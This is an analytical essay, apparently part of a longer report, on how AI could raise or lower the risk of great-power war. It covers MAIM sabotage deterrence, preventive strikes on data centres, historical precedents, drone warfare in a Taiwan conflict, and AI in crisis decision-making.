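A government that feared a rival's AI would threaten its nuclear deterrent by tracking its submarines could try to stop the AI programme first, by sabotage or with missiles. Many people who expect AI to cause a war imagine it starting this way, but one of the best-known plans for keeping the peace relies on the threat of such attacks.

### Deterrence by sabotage

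*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that states would disable a rival's project to build superintelligence before it was finished. The paper assumes that no great power would let a rival succeed, because a rival that kept control of the superintelligence could dominate everyone else, and one that lost control would endanger everyone. Governments that expect this response should therefore be deterred from starting such a project. The paper calls this form of deterrence mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction (MAD), the Cold War standoff in which neither superpower could attack without being destroyed in return.

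The attacks would follow an escalation ladder, a series of increasingly severe steps that gives the other side time to back down. After spying on a project, a state might secretly sabotage a training run, the long computation that produces an AI model. It could then move to open cyberattacks, physical attacks on data centres and finally wider hostilities against targets unrelated to AI.

Hendrycks and colleagues' main example of a project worth deterring is an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems carry out AI research without people. They don't want states to attack every AI project. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) argue that an intelligence recursion would be easy to attack because the data centres are too large and hot to bury easily, security at most laboratories is lax, and the supply of advanced chips is fragile. They want governments to discuss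 their red lines, let each other check on their AI projects, and avoid protecting those projects so heavily that it looks like an escalation. They think the threat of sabotage would give states a reason to accept inspections, which could later support a proper agreement.

### Where the red line would be

Progress towards superintelligence may not be as obvious as a nuclear attack. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Delaney point out that the United States could approach superintelligence in small steps, none of which China would think worth a war.

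*Refining MAIM* (2025), by David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, adds that automated AI research is a very late place to draw the line. A model that is good at ordinary programming will probably be good at AI research too, and developers can improve it further after training. Even they can't predict how good it will become, and a foreign government has to judge from outside. Abecassis also finds the argument about inspections circular. A state would threaten sabotage to obtain inspections, but without inspections it couldn't tell when to carry out the threat.

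Hendrycks and Khoja reply that in most projections a recursion takes months or years to produce superintelligence, which leaves time to act. They also think vague red lines can work. American generals have suggested that a destructive enough cyberattack could bring a nuclear response, and nobody has tested that threat by shutting down the American power grid. But a grid failure would be obvious, whereas under MAIM the state making the threat first has to find out that its rival has crossed the line.

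How much a state can find out about a rival's AI programme depends on the technology. Training the most advanced models currently takes many thousands of chips, so a large project is hard to hide. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) notes that security would have to be strong enough to keep out criminals and terrorists but weak enough for rival governments to monitor and sabotage the project. That range is narrow, and a company that tightened its security for good reasons could accidentally shut those governments out. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) expects that more efficient methods and training spread over many sites will eventually make huge data centres unnecessary. A government that attacked with missiles might then hit the wrong site.

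### What sabotage could achieve

Sabotage might only delay a project, because developers watch a training run closely and can go back to a saved copy if something goes wrong. Abecassis cites Stuxnet, a computer worm that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges but probably affected only 11 per cent of those it could have reached.

Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025), in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, object that a state that gave in to the threat would lose its programme, which is roughly what it would lose in an attack, so it might as well carry on and hope not to be attacked. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that the threat is useful even against a state determined to race, because that state would have to spend money on protection instead of research and would reveal its intentions by refusing inspections. This is a fair reply if the aim is to slow the race down, but it gives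 less support to the claim that nobody would start one.

Fear of retaliation could deter China from sabotage. Wildeford and Delaney note that the 2018 US Nuclear Posture Review allowed for a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, doubts that either country could hit hundreds of AI targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. A state might also reach superintelligence before anyone attacked, and then use it to block the attack. Rehman and colleagues feared that each side would watch the other almost to the point of paranoia, in a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror".

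Hendrycks and Khoja say critics should compare MAIM to the American effort to stop Iran from building nuclear weapons, rather than judge it by the standards of MAD. MAIM doesn't require the saboteur to survive a first strike, and it can deter even if nobody can prove who did the damage. That answers several of Wildeford and Delaney's points, but it doesn't deal with the victim retaliating, which is how sabotage would become a war.

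They also argue that poor intelligence and sudden breakthroughs would make any race to superintelligence dangerous, with or without MAIM. They are right, and talks about red lines would be useful even if one rejects the rest of their argument. But MAIM also requires states to leave their most valuable projects exposed. Second-strike capability removed most of the reason to shoot first in the Cold War, but a state close to superintelligence with vulnerable data centres would have a strong reason to disable its rival's means of attack.

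Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, puts numbers on the argument:

- There is a 70 per cent chance that China would expect to be almost totally disempowered if the United States alone developed superintelligence.
- If so, there is a 60 per cent chance that China would delay American AI by at least six months through sabotage.
- If it did, there is a 60 per cent chance that the United States would back down.

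Multiplying these probabilities gives about a 25 per cent chance that MAIM works as described. They also imply a 17 per cent chance that China attacks and the United States doesn't back down. That second figure is not a forecast of war by 2028, because the estimate has no date, the sabotage could consist of cyberattacks, and refusing to back down need not lead to fighting. Delaney adds that attacks on American soil would seem less outlandish if the two countries were already fighting over Taiwan. A war over Taiwan could therefore lead to attacks on AI programmes, as well as the other way round.

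### When leaders would choose to attack

Zachary Burdette and Hiwot Demelash of RAND study the decision more generally in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2025). Using a framework of four variables, they conclude that the probability of a preventive war over AGI is low in absolute terms. Clark (2025), in *Import AI 430*, quotes the four variables from a later version of the paper.

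The risk of an attack depends partly on the shift in power that leaders expect. It is highest if they believe that AGI will bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages, that this will happen quickly, and that the first state to build it will stay ahead. Slow adoption would weaken the motive to attack.

Another factor in the framework is whether an attack would work. An AGI programme is more vulnerable if it depends on a few enormous data centres, and less so if the country can continue the work elsewhere. Rendall and colleagues doubt that a state could eliminate a rival's programme at all.

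An attack by the United States or China on the other would also risk nuclear war. Leaders would have to believe they could keep the fighting limited, since a general war might ruin their country as surely as the AI they were trying to stop.

Finally, leaders may think that conflict is coming anyway, either as a war or as unacceptable demands from a rival that has grown stronger. A Chinese government that expected the United States to use AGI to force it to give up Taiwan would have more reason to act early.

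A simple calculation can combine these variables. Suppose domination by a rival would be as bad as a major war. An attack is then worth it if it lowers the probability of domination by more than it raises the probability of war. The figures below are invented.

| Type of attack | Chance that it starts a major war | Share of the danger it removes | Attack if domination is more likely than | Same, if war is 50% likely anyway |
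|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattack | 2% | 20% | 10% | 5% |
| Missile strike | 40% | 60% | 67% | 33% |

The threshold for a cyberattack, for example, is 2 per cent divided by 20 per cent, or 10 per cent. The thresholds in the last column are half as high, because an attack can only start a war that wasn't going to happen anyway.

A leader who puts the chance of domination at 5 per cent does nothing in the first case, while one who puts it at 40 per cent orders a cyberattack, so the decision depends heavily on what leaders believe, even when the weapons and data centres are the same. A leader who can choose either method will prefer missiles only if domination is more than 95 per cent likely, because a cyberattack removes some of the danger at much lower risk. If war is 50 per cent likely anyway, that threshold falls to about 48 per cent. On these numbers, a cyberattack seems more likely than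 a missile strike unless the two countries already expect to fight.

Clark concludes from the RAND paper that telling leaders how powerful AI might become helps them prepare but could also make them more willing to attack. MAIM has the same problem, since it deters only governments that take superintelligence seriously. Mazarr thinks neither the American nor the Chinese government currently sees a decisive moment approaching. American officials assume they are ahead, and most reports suggest that Chinese experts expect a gradual competition in which putting AI to use matters as much as having the best model.

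Burdette and Demelash also find that a state is more likely to attack to preserve its own monopoly on AGI than to prevent a rival from gaining one. A later version, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, reaches the same conclusion. This fits the two-period example, in which a state attacks only if its odds of winning today are better than even. A country that already has AGI is strong and stands to lose its lead, while a country that is behind is more likely to lose a war it starts. Most of the debate about MAIM is about a Chinese attack on an American project. If Burdette and Demelash are right, an American attack on a Chinese project that was about to catch up deserves at least as much attention.

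Burdette and three colleagues have since examined other ways AI might cause a war. A RAND newsletter summed up the message of their Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists article, *Six Ways AI Could Cause the Next Big War, and Why It Probably Won't*, as "don't lose sleep".

### Past decisions to attack or hold back

The closest precedents are decisions about other countries' nuclear programmes.

| Year | Possible attacker | Target | Target's nuclear weapons at the time | Decision |
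|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1945–49 | United States | Soviet Union | None until August 1949 | No attack |
| 1963–64 | United States | China | None until October 1964 | Considered an attack, but held back |
| 1969 | Soviet Union | China | A few | Considered an attack, but held back |
| 1981 | Israel | Iraq | None | Bombed a reactor |
| 1994 | United States | North Korea | Probably none | Planned a strike, then negotiated |
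| 2003 | United States | Iraq | None | Invaded |
| 2007 | Israel | Syria | None | Bombed a reactor |
| 2025 | Israel and the United States | Iran | None | Bombed nuclear sites |

All four attacks were on much weaker states without nuclear weapons. A war against the Soviet Union or China would have been enormous even before either had the bomb, and North Korea could have shelled Seoul. These are well-known cases rather than a full sample, but they suggest that leaders attack when they expect the target to have few ways of hitting back, a description that fits neither the United States nor China.

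The American atomic monopoly is also a problem for Burdette and Demelash's finding. The United States had the best opportunity any country has had to preserve a monopoly on a revolutionary weapon, and did not take it. One could answer that it had few bombs at first and faced a huge Soviet army in Europe, whereas AGI might give its owner a much greater advantage. That answer requires AGI to be useful in war very soon after its invention, and CNAS points out that turning AGI into power might sometimes be unworkable.

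Bombing also doesn't always end a programme. After Israel destroyed Iraq's reactor in 1981, Iraq put more effort into a secret weapons programme. Syria did not rebuild the reactor that Israel bombed there. An attack on an AI programme would probably turn out more like the Iraqi case, because researchers would still know how to train the model and might have a copy of it elsewhere.

### Evidence from exercises

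RAND has run a series of exercises called "Day After AGI", in which participants advise the American president during an imagined crisis. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes six runs of one scenario. Participants first learned that China had begun a $200 billion programme to reach AGI within 12 months. Then a leading American company said it had passed what it considered the threshold for AGI and asked for government support.

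Participants who thought the first country to reach AGI would gain a lasting advantage favoured more aggressive responses, even at some risk to stability with China. Those more worried about AI safety were more willing to give up part of the American lead for an understanding with Beijing. They also wanted better ways to check the technical claims, since the Chinese timetable or the company's announcement might be false.

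This is consistent with Burdette and Demelash's view that beliefs are important. But people in an exercise don't face a nuclear war if they are wrong, and these participants were advising on the American response, so their choices are weak evidence of how Beijing would decide. The published takeaways also omit the share of participants who favoured each response, so they can't be used to estimate the probability of an attack.

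Abecassis reports on a different set of exercises, including one based on the AI 2027 scenario, in which the American and Chinese teams often sabotaged each other in secret. This slowed both programmes, but even unrestricted spying, cyberattacks and missile strikes never halted AI development in the games Abecassis had seen. There were few of these games, and their designers had to decide how well sabotage works. Still, the result is plausible, and it resembles a long contest of hidden attacks more than peace through deterrence or open war.

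Such a contest could still go wrong. RAND's *Infinite Potential* describes another of the Day After AGI exercises, in which a mock meeting of senior American officials responded to a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents. One of the main problems was establishing who was responsible. Even if Hendrycks and Khoja are right that sabotage can deter without proof of who did it, a government whose data centres suddenly fail might blame a rival for an accident, or for something its own AI had done.

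### Data centres as targets

Strikes on Chinese data centres became a public proposal in 2026. In CNAS's August 2026 report on AGI, Jacob Stokes, who worked on national security in the Obama administration, set out diplomatic, espionage, cyber and military options for stopping China. According to 华侨网, a Chinese-language news site, these options include strikes on data centres that train or run Chinese AGI systems, and preventive strikes before China has AGI (*鲁莽至极”，美智库竟提议“军事打击”中国数据中心*, 2026). At an online event on 3 September, Stokes said that the Pentagon, the NSA and other agencies should start working out what intelligence they would need to justify such steps. *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes* (Wilkins, 2026) presented this as a call for the United States to begin preparing drills.

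Stokes was asking for preparation, not an immediate attack, and a think tank doesn't make American policy. Stokes also conceded that American intelligence agencies had not for decades been organised to steal technological secrets, so Washington may lack the information needed to justify a strike. William Hartung, an arms analyst at the Project On Government Oversight, called it extremely reckless to strike data centres because of how China might use them in future, and warned of a war between two nuclear powers. The title of the Chinese article repeats that criticism. Even so, Chinese planners now have a published American list of such options, and they can't be sure Washington will ignore it.

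In March 2026 Iran attacked Amazon data centres in the Gulf. This shows that a state at odds with the United States may treat commercial computing as a military target, and that distance from the front offers little protection. But it is weak evidence about whether a state would attack an American or Chinese AI programme to stop it. The Gulf countries that host the data centres, unlike the United States and China, have no nuclear weapons, and there is no sign that Iran was trying to stop anyone from building AGI.

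New American data centres may still be tempting targets. Vogt and Kollars (2026), in *Data Center Warfare*, expect the largest campuses to become high-value targets. Defense.info notes that many facilities serve both civilian and military customers, which makes it easier for an attacker to call them legitimate targets. It also reports grid operators' warning that the power system was not built to handle suddenly losing one massive facility. An attack intended only to delay an AI model could therefore black out homes and hospitals, and the victim might respond to the blackout as well as to the loss of the model.

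### Making an attack less tempting

Amoah, Bazilian and Matisek (2026) argue in *When the Cloud Becomes a Target* that governments should spread data centres out and treat them as critical infrastructure. Burdette and Demelash also recommend dispersed and hardened data centres with spare capacity, so that AGI doesn't depend on a few vulnerable sites. In the calculation above, if better protection halved the share of the danger that a cyberattack could remove, a leader would have to think domination 20 per cent likely, rather than 10 per cent, before ordering one. If it halved the share that a missile strike could remove, the strike would not be justified even if domination were certain.

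Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, build a broader policy on this idea. They want the United States to make its AI industry more resilient and develop defences against a rival's AI-enabled forces. Their strategy is meant to avoid disaster whichever way the AI race goes, rather than to win the race or slow it down. The intent is that a country that fell behind for a while would not feel it had to attack. Mazarr's similar proposal, called Resilient Equilibrium, adds formal promises by both countries not to attack each other's AI programmes.

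Hendrycks and Khoja, who defend MAIM, think that an opaque and heavily protected race would cause panic. Building the protection could be dangerous, since a rival might attack before it lost the chance. But exposed data centres keep the peace only if the threat of sabotage stops countries from racing, and the exercises give little reason to expect that. Protecting the data centres while letting the rival see roughly what happens inside them looks safer than leaving them exposed or hiding them.

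Protection doesn't remove the fear of what a country would do with AGI. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) considers how the United States could show that it would not use powerful AI to threaten other countries' survival. Any such promise faces the commitment problem, and the paper adds that a country's intentions might change, because new leaders take over or because power changes the current ones.

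Public promises are therefore weak on their own. Patell and Guest also discuss writing respect for other countries' sovereignty into the rules that govern how AI models behave, using hardware to block certain AI capabilities, and changing how the government authorises the use of AI or goes to war. The strongest measures would make it difficult or impossible for the United States to threaten a rival's survival even if it wanted to, but some of them depend on technology that doesn't exist yet.

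Reassuring a rival is easier if the rival is unsure of the threat. Suppose Beijing sees a 50 per cent chance of each of three things: that AI can give a country a decisive strategic advantage, that the United States would get it if so, and that Washington would then use it to threaten China's survival. The combined chance is 12.5 per cent, just above the 10 per cent threshold for a cyberattack in the earlier table. If American restraint lowered the last estimate to 25 per cent, the combined chance would be about 6 per cent, and Beijing would do better to wait. Washington would therefore need only to make its restraint somewhat more believable, not to prove that its intentions were harmless.

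American fears also matter, especially if a country with a lead is more likely to attack. CSIS's *AI and Grand Strategy* argues that China's pursuit of AI dominance is not an existential threat to the United States, which still has its nuclear deterrent. An administration that believed this would have little reason to bomb a Chinese data centre.

States could promise not to attack and set clearer limits on military AI before 2028, because these remedies need only political decisions. Dispersing the largest data centres would take longer, and companies are still building enormous ones.

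## Whether AI favours the attacker or the defender in the Taiwan Strait

A war over Taiwan by 2028 would probably involve AI mostly in ordinary weapons, such as cheap drones that can steer themselves. China, Taiwan and the United States are all developing them. Whether these drones make war more likely depends partly on whether they help an attacker more than a defender.

### Why the balance matters

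The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines the offence–defence balance as the relative advantage between attackers and defenders. This balance affects the chance of war partly by changing how tempting it is to strike first. In the earlier example from Fearon's model, no deal could hold because moving first was worth 25 percentage points and the combined costs of war were 20. If better defences cut the advantage of moving first to 15 points, a deal would become possible.

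Defences can also remove the motive for preventive war. In the two-period example, a state had that motive only if its odds of winning were better than even, so weapons that pushed China's odds of taking Taiwan below a half would make an invasion much less attractive.

Kempkey and colleagues think a defensive advantage is stabilising, but they consider it unsettled whether AI creates one. The war in Ukraine suggests that it might, because cheap drones and constant surveillance have caused ruinous losses in massed armoured assaults there. But invading Taiwan would require a landing across 160 kilometres of water, which is a different problem from a tank assault, and a blockade differs from both.

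### RAND's four competitions

In *How Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Four Essential Competitions in Future Warfare*, Burdette and six RAND colleagues (2026) divided warfare into four contests and asked how AI could change each. They call their assessment preliminary.

They expect AI to favour quantity over quality. They use Lanchester's square law, an old model of attrition in which a force's strength is the quality of its units multiplied by the square of their number. Germany's Me 262 jet had roughly a nine-to-one advantage in lethality over the American P-51 in 1945, but three times as many P-51s would have cancelled it out. ScienceBlog's *The Next War Will Be Won by Whoever Has the Most Expendable Robots* gives a modern version, in which 300 fighters with the same nine-to-one advantage meet 950 simpler drones. The fighters' strength is 9 × 300², or 810,000, and the drones' is 950²,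 or 902,500, so the drones win with about 300 left.

Having more aircraft has always helped, and AI could make them cheaper. RAND estimates that China's crewed J-20 costs 4.7 times as much as a robotic fighter would, so 950 robotic fighters would cost about as much as 200 J-20s. Under Lanchester's square law, a force's strength grows with the square of its numbers, but the law assumes that every aircraft can fire at any enemy aircraft. Over the strait, many would be refuelling, out of range or destroyed on the ground.

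The second contest is between hiding and finding. Burdette and colleagues think AI could thicken the fog of war, though many people expect it to make the battlefield transparent. AI could run what they call "fog of war machines", which would coordinate decoys, fake radio traffic and movements timed for gaps in satellite coverage. They argue that no AI can analyse information it doesn't have. They also argue, less convincingly, that combining data from many sensors is NP-hard, meaning that no known method solves every large case quickly. Ordinary cases may be much easier.

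They favour mission command, in which senior officers set the aims and local units decide how to achieve them, because headquarters and front-line units will still know different things. They expect neither a single AI general nor swarms that decide everything for themselves.

In cyberspace, attackers currently have the advantage because they need to find only one flaw, while defenders have to protect everything. AI could reverse this by helping programmers write code with far fewer flaws, although the AI systems that guard a network would also become targets. The change may take years, since armies and power companies still run a lot of old code. Meanwhile, *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026), another RAND study, found that AI is already helping attackers.

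These findings led RAND to advise American forces to use AI for mass, deception, mission command and cyber resilience. Only the cyber finding is directly about attack and defence. Mass helps the country that can build more, and China can build more drones. Deception mostly helps Taiwan, because the defender in an invasion can more easily stay still and hidden.

### The invasion before AI

The best-known baseline is *The First Battle of the Next War* (Cancian, Cancian and Heginbotham, 2023), which reports a CSIS wargame of a Chinese landing that was run 24 times. Teams of experts played China, Taiwan, Japan and the United States in a war set in 2026. Each turn covered three and a half days, and most games lasted three to four weeks, according to Vermilion China's *CSIS Wargame Analysis*. The designers decided the outcome of each battle by comparing it with past operations and using estimates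 of how often each weapon hits its target.

In most scenarios of the CSIS wargame, the United States, Taiwan and Japan defeated the invasion. They lost dozens of ships, hundreds of aircraft and tens of thousands of service members, and CSIS concluded that the losses would weaken America's global position for many years. The designers chose how many optimistic and pessimistic scenarios to run, so the share of victories is not the probability that an invasion would fail. The game is more useful for showing what the result depends on. If China's amphibious fleet survives and can keep landing fresh troops, China will eventually overwhelm Taiwan, possibly in less than ten weeks.

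Cheap weapons that sink ships should therefore help the defence a great deal, and the results of war games that include them tend to support this. The War Zone's *Massive Drone Swarm Over Strait Decisive In Taiwan Conflict Wargames* reports that networked, highly autonomous drones were decisive for the defence in games run by the US Air Force, some with outside organisations. The Atlantic Council's *Aquatic Tiger* (2026) describes a game that explored how long-range underwater drones could help the United States deter or counter a Chinese attack, and lists the drones' technical and tactical limits. The designers of these games have to assume how well the drones work, so the games are weaker evidence than real battles.

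### From warning to resupply

An invasion would need many ships, and AI could help American and Taiwanese analysts spot the preparations by comparing satellite images, shipping data and radio traffic. *To China's War Planners, AI is Just Another Thing to Deceive* (Singer and Graham, 2025) describes how the PLA trains its troops to defeat this kind of analysis by changing how vehicles look to cameras, radar and heat sensors, and by feeding false data to an enemy's AI. The PLA could hardly hide a whole fleet, but it might hide the fleet's purpose by assembling it for what looks like an exercise. AI probably gives the defender more warning overall, but this helps only if Taiwan uses the time to disperse its forces.

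China would probably begin an attack by firing missiles at air defences, runways and command posts, and AI could help the attacker at this stage. During the 2026 war on Iran, American forces struck more than 13,000 targets. They used AI to combine intelligence, rank targets and plan which aircraft and weapons to send, according to Foreign Policy's *How the Pentagon Can Manage the Risks of AI Warfare* (2026). This suggests that a well-equipped attacker can use AI to run a very large bombing campaign, though the count doesn't show how many of those targets would have been struck without AI, or how many mistakes AI caused.

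Cheap drones could also wear down Taiwan's air defences before the fleet sailed. Global Taiwan Institute's *A Cost Too High to Protect the Sky?* (2026) puts the price of a Patriot interceptor at $3 million to $4 million and that of a Shahed, the Iranian-designed attack drone that Russia uses against Ukraine, at $20,000 to $50,000. One interceptor therefore costs the same as 60 to 200 Shaheds. Small Wars Journal (2026) argues that China could send thousands of drones for the price of one interceptor. That is true only of small quadcopters costing a few thousand dollars each, which can't fly the 160 kilometres to Taiwan and would need ships to carry them close.

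AI should help Taiwan most during the crossing. At 15 knots, a ship takes almost six hours to travel 160 kilometres, and it has nowhere to hide. Under the American and Taiwanese plan known as "Hellscape", large numbers of fairly cheap drones in the air, on the surface and underwater would attack the fleet during those hours. War on the Rocks' *Hellscape Taiwan* (2026) describes an imagined invasion in 2029. The first attack comes 80 kilometres from the coast, when autonomous vehicles waiting on the seabed blow up under troop transports. Escorts turn to hunt for more of them, and then waves of attack drones, decoys and anti-ship missiles arrive from every direction.

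China's obvious answer to drones is jamming. On a visit to Ukraine, Scharre (2024) found that most drones were piloted remotely and were useless without a radio link, as he reports in *Four Battlegrounds for Artificial Intelligence*. Onboard AI guidance removes the need for that link. The Economist's *China se enfrentaría a un “paisaje infernal” en una guerra por Taiwán* (2026) explains that drones cut off from their operators could navigate by inertial sensors and recognise ships from images. They could also use AI to choose targets, dodge defences and coordinate with each other. These abilities don't require the most advanced AI. *The LLM Mirage* (2026) argues that a small specialised model that makes a cheap drone more likely to hit its target can matter more in war than a far more powerful general model.

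Suppose the invasion fleet has 200 troop ships and each takes five hits to disable, or 1,000 hits in all. If jamming leaves remotely piloted drones with a 2 per cent chance of hitting, Taiwan needs 50,000 of them. If onboard guidance raises the chance to 10 per cent, it needs 10,000. But if China sends four decoy vessels with every troop ship and the drones can't tell them apart, Taiwan needs 50,000 again. Decoys could therefore cancel the whole gain from onboard guidance, although 800 convincing ones would be hard to find and crew.

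Ships that reached the coast would meet more drones, along with mines and artillery. In exercises on 27 August 2026, Taiwanese units used drones to find targets for their guns, according to the Institute for the Study of War's *China-Taiwan Update, September 1, 2026*. Ukraine's experience is most relevant at this stage, because troops leaving a beach are exposed much like troops crossing a field. ChinaTalk's *Trump's Pivot to Putin*, a podcast from February 2025, puts Ukraine's hit rate with cheap precision weapons at more than 80 per cent. But Chinese troops would bring drones too, and once they were ashore the drones' short range would no longer be a handicap. The front in Ukraine has moved slowly in both directions. A similar front would be a good result for Taiwan if Chinese troops held only a beach, but a much worse one if they already held a port.

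Shugart (2026), in *The Risks of Downplaying China's Military*, points to civilian ferries that China has modified to launch amphibious armoured vehicles, and to special equipment for bringing forces ashore where there are no docks. These let China land in more places, so Taiwan has more coast to defend, but they don't make the ships any harder to sink.

Ships must also keep returning with food, fuel and ammunition. If China loses 10 per cent of them on each crossing, 59 per cent are left after five crossings. If AI-guided weapons raise the loss to 20 per cent, only 33 per cent are left. China could use cyberattacks to cut power to Taiwanese drone factories and command posts, while the United States could attack the software that runs Chinese ports. In the near term, AI probably makes both kinds of attack easier.

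Taiwan has its own supply problem because it is an island and could not bring in parts by land the way Ukraine has throughout its war. It plans to buy 208,200 attack drones, which would last about three weeks if it used 10,000 a day. The shorter CSIS war games lasted about that long.

The Economist reports that American strategists used to say an attacker needed three times the defender's firepower and now say 20 or even 30 times. China's official defence budget is roughly ten times Taiwan's, so by that very crude measure of firepower China would meet the old requirement but not the new one. The strategists have not shown how they derive an estimate for a landing from battles in Ukraine and the Middle East, and they have an interest in sounding confident. Even so, at every stage from the crossing onwards, the weapons AI improves most are cheap ones that can wait for an exposed target, and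 China's invading forces would have to expose themselves.

### A blockade reverses the roles

In a blockade, the exposed ships are the ones supplying Taiwan, which imports nearly all its energy and needs tankers to keep arriving. China could watch the approaches with drones, use AI to track every merchant ship, and threaten a few of them from positions near its own coast. Taiwan has to destroy much of a fleet to defeat an invasion, but China could enforce a blockade without sinking many ships, because insurers would withdraw cover and crews would refuse to sail before it had to.

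CNA's *PRC Concepts for UAV Swarms in Future Warfare* (2025) reviews Chinese military writings from 2020 to 2024 and discusses how drones might support an amphibious assault or a blockade of Taiwan.

Taiwan could attack the blockading ships with its own drones, but if China called the operation a customs inspection and used its coast guard, Taiwan would have to fire first. Some Taiwanese officers worry that spending on drones will crowd out fighters, warships and Patriot missiles, and others argue that Taiwan needs conventional forces to deal with a blockade, according to 愛傳媒's *《經濟學人》揭台海「地獄景象」3缺口 無人機塞滿台海能讓習近平不敢開戰？* (2026), a Taiwanese summary of The Economist's reporting. Escorting a tanker takes ships that can shoot down missiles, inspect, warn and wait, none of which a swarm of attack drones does well.

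CSIS has also wargamed a blockade of Taiwan 26 times. *Lights Out?* describes how the designers modelled the amount of shipping available, how much of it got through, and how the cargo affected Taiwan's energy supply. They ran the models one week at a time, and players chose their next moves after each week. In the games where players chose how far to escalate, some went to a high level of violence and others found a way to limit it. The outcome therefore depended a good deal on political choices, which better drones can't determine.

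AI seems to make a blockade somewhat more attractive to China than an invasion. A wargame in August 2025, in which twenty-five experts at Syracuse University planned an attack from Beijing's side, gives this a little support. *A Wargame to Take Taiwan, from China's Perspective* (War on the Rocks, 2025) suggests that American planning for a massive landing may misjudge what China would do. If drones deter a landing, some of the risk may shift to a blockade.

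### The three drone programmes

None of the three countries has yet shown that it can use AI-guided drones on the scale these plans require.

| Country | Plans and capacity | Main obstacles |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 200,000 low-cost drones by 2027 | Few parts from outside China, slow testing, most systems still experimental |
| Taiwan | 208,200 attack drones, 1,446 surveillance drones and 1,320 small attack boats | Money, workers and yearly budget disputes |
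| China | Civilian factories that could reportedly make almost a billion armed drones a year | The cheapest models can't cross the strait, and its forces have not used swarms in a war |

The American and Taiwanese figures come from 愛傳媒 and the Chinese estimate from Small Wars Journal. The Chinese figure assumes that the government orders factories to convert and that they can get enough explosives and guidance parts, so it is an upper limit, not a forecast. It still shows how large China's manufacturing advantage is. American companies may have the best AI models, but drones also need motors and batteries, and China makes most of the world's supply.

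In *Realizing the Promise of the Drone Revolution*, Osburg, Lathrop and colleagues (2026) argue that large numbers of cheap drones could let the United States deter or defeat a major power that has larger forces. But Michael Horowitz, who worked on drone policy at the Pentagon under Biden, told The Economist that few American systems had reached mass production. The war with Iran has also drawn away some of the systems that the United States designed for Taiwan.

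Taiwan's parliament passed a drone law in August 2026 that provides for about NT$240 billion over six years. The government had wanted a special multi-year budget under the defence ministry, but ChinaTalk's *Can Taiwan Build Drones* reports that parliament will decide on the money in instalments, each open to party disputes. Chen Ping-hui, an engineering professor who helps lead the economics ministry's expert group on drones, estimates that a high-intensity war could require four million drones and 10,000 drone boats. Taiwan's plan covers about 5 per cent of the drones and 13 per cent of the boats.

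China treats AI as central to modernising its forces. RAND (2026) describes this "intelligentization" as one of Xi Jinping's top priorities. According to 愛傳媒, Chinese commentators at first mocked the Hellscape plan but have since begun studying how to counter it.

### Who gets there first

If Beijing believes that drones will eventually close the strait to its fleet, it has a reason to attack before they are in place. A defence that will be strong in 2032 can therefore make war more likely in 2028. In the two-period example, though, a state with a 60 per cent chance of winning attacked only if it expected that chance to fall very steeply.

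Such a window could open under the published schedules. If Taiwan's first yearly instalment pays for drones delivered in 2027, and the number bought is proportional to the money spent, Taiwan will have about 35,000 of its planned 208,200 attack drones at the start of 2028. The United States might have its 200,000 by then, but they would be of little use if they were still in warehouses in America, and many would lack the range for a fight at sea.

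A window of opportunity gives China a reason to attack only if it expects to win. The CSIS war games suggest that it would probably lose to the United States, Taiwan and Japan even without Hellscape, so its motive for a preventive war depends on believing that America will stay out. The Economist reports that American and Taiwanese commanders think an attack before the end of the decade is unlikely.

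China could gain a temporary lead of its own, for example by fielding large autonomous swarms while Taiwan still relied on a few hundred expensive interceptors. Brookings warns that a partial lead in AI won't make victory quick or predictable. *The Dangerous Delusion of the Knock-Out Blow* (Small Wars Journal, 2026) summarises a similar view of modern war from "Easier to Start, Harder to Win", an essay by Shashank Joshi, The Economist's defence editor. Chinese leaders who had watched Russia's war in Ukraine would have good reason to agree. But a lead in drones would look most usable in a blockade, because China could begin with a few inspections and stop if the United States sent its navy.

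## What AI advice does to decisions in a crisis

A blockade that began with a few inspections would force leaders in Beijing, Taipei and Washington to make many decisions within days while knowing little about each other's intentions. AI could make such a crisis more dangerous by leaving leaders less time to decide, making some decisions for them, or giving them bad advice. Good advice could also help them avoid a war.

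### Less time and fewer human decisions

Faster analysis can give leaders more time to decide. If AI sorts the radar and satellite reports in one minute instead of ten, a president gains nine minutes to think. But the president may not dare to use them if the other side can also act sooner. Rendall and colleagues expect an AI race to automate more of warfare and so leave less time for decisions in a crisis. Having less time matters most in a clash at sea or a missile alert. An invasion of Taiwan would take weeks or months to prepare, so a few minutes would hardly affect whether China launched one.

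Militaries may fully automate some decisions. If hundreds of drones attack a ship, its crew may have to let the defences fire automatically, because no officer could approve every shot. If the defences hit the wrong target, the other side could easily think someone had ordered the attack.

Governments even have a reason to automate nuclear retaliation. Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, cites experimental evidence that a nuclear threat may be more believable if it is automated, because people have less chance to back out. The Soviet Union built a partly automatic system, nicknamed the "dead hand", to retaliate if an attack killed its leaders. Rendall and colleagues think such systems might appeal to weaker states that are losing ground. They also warn that AI may miss things people grasp intuitively, and that an enemy could trick it.

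A leader can keep the formal authority to decide but in practice leave the decision to an AI. People tend to trust a machine over their own judgement, a habit called automation bias. Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024), in *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, warn that officials could come to carry out an AI system's proposals with so little thought that the AI would effectively be in charge. In 1983 the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov trusted his own judgement over his computers. They reported five American missiles, but he correctly judged this a false alarm, partly because a real attack would have involved many more.

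### The first experiments

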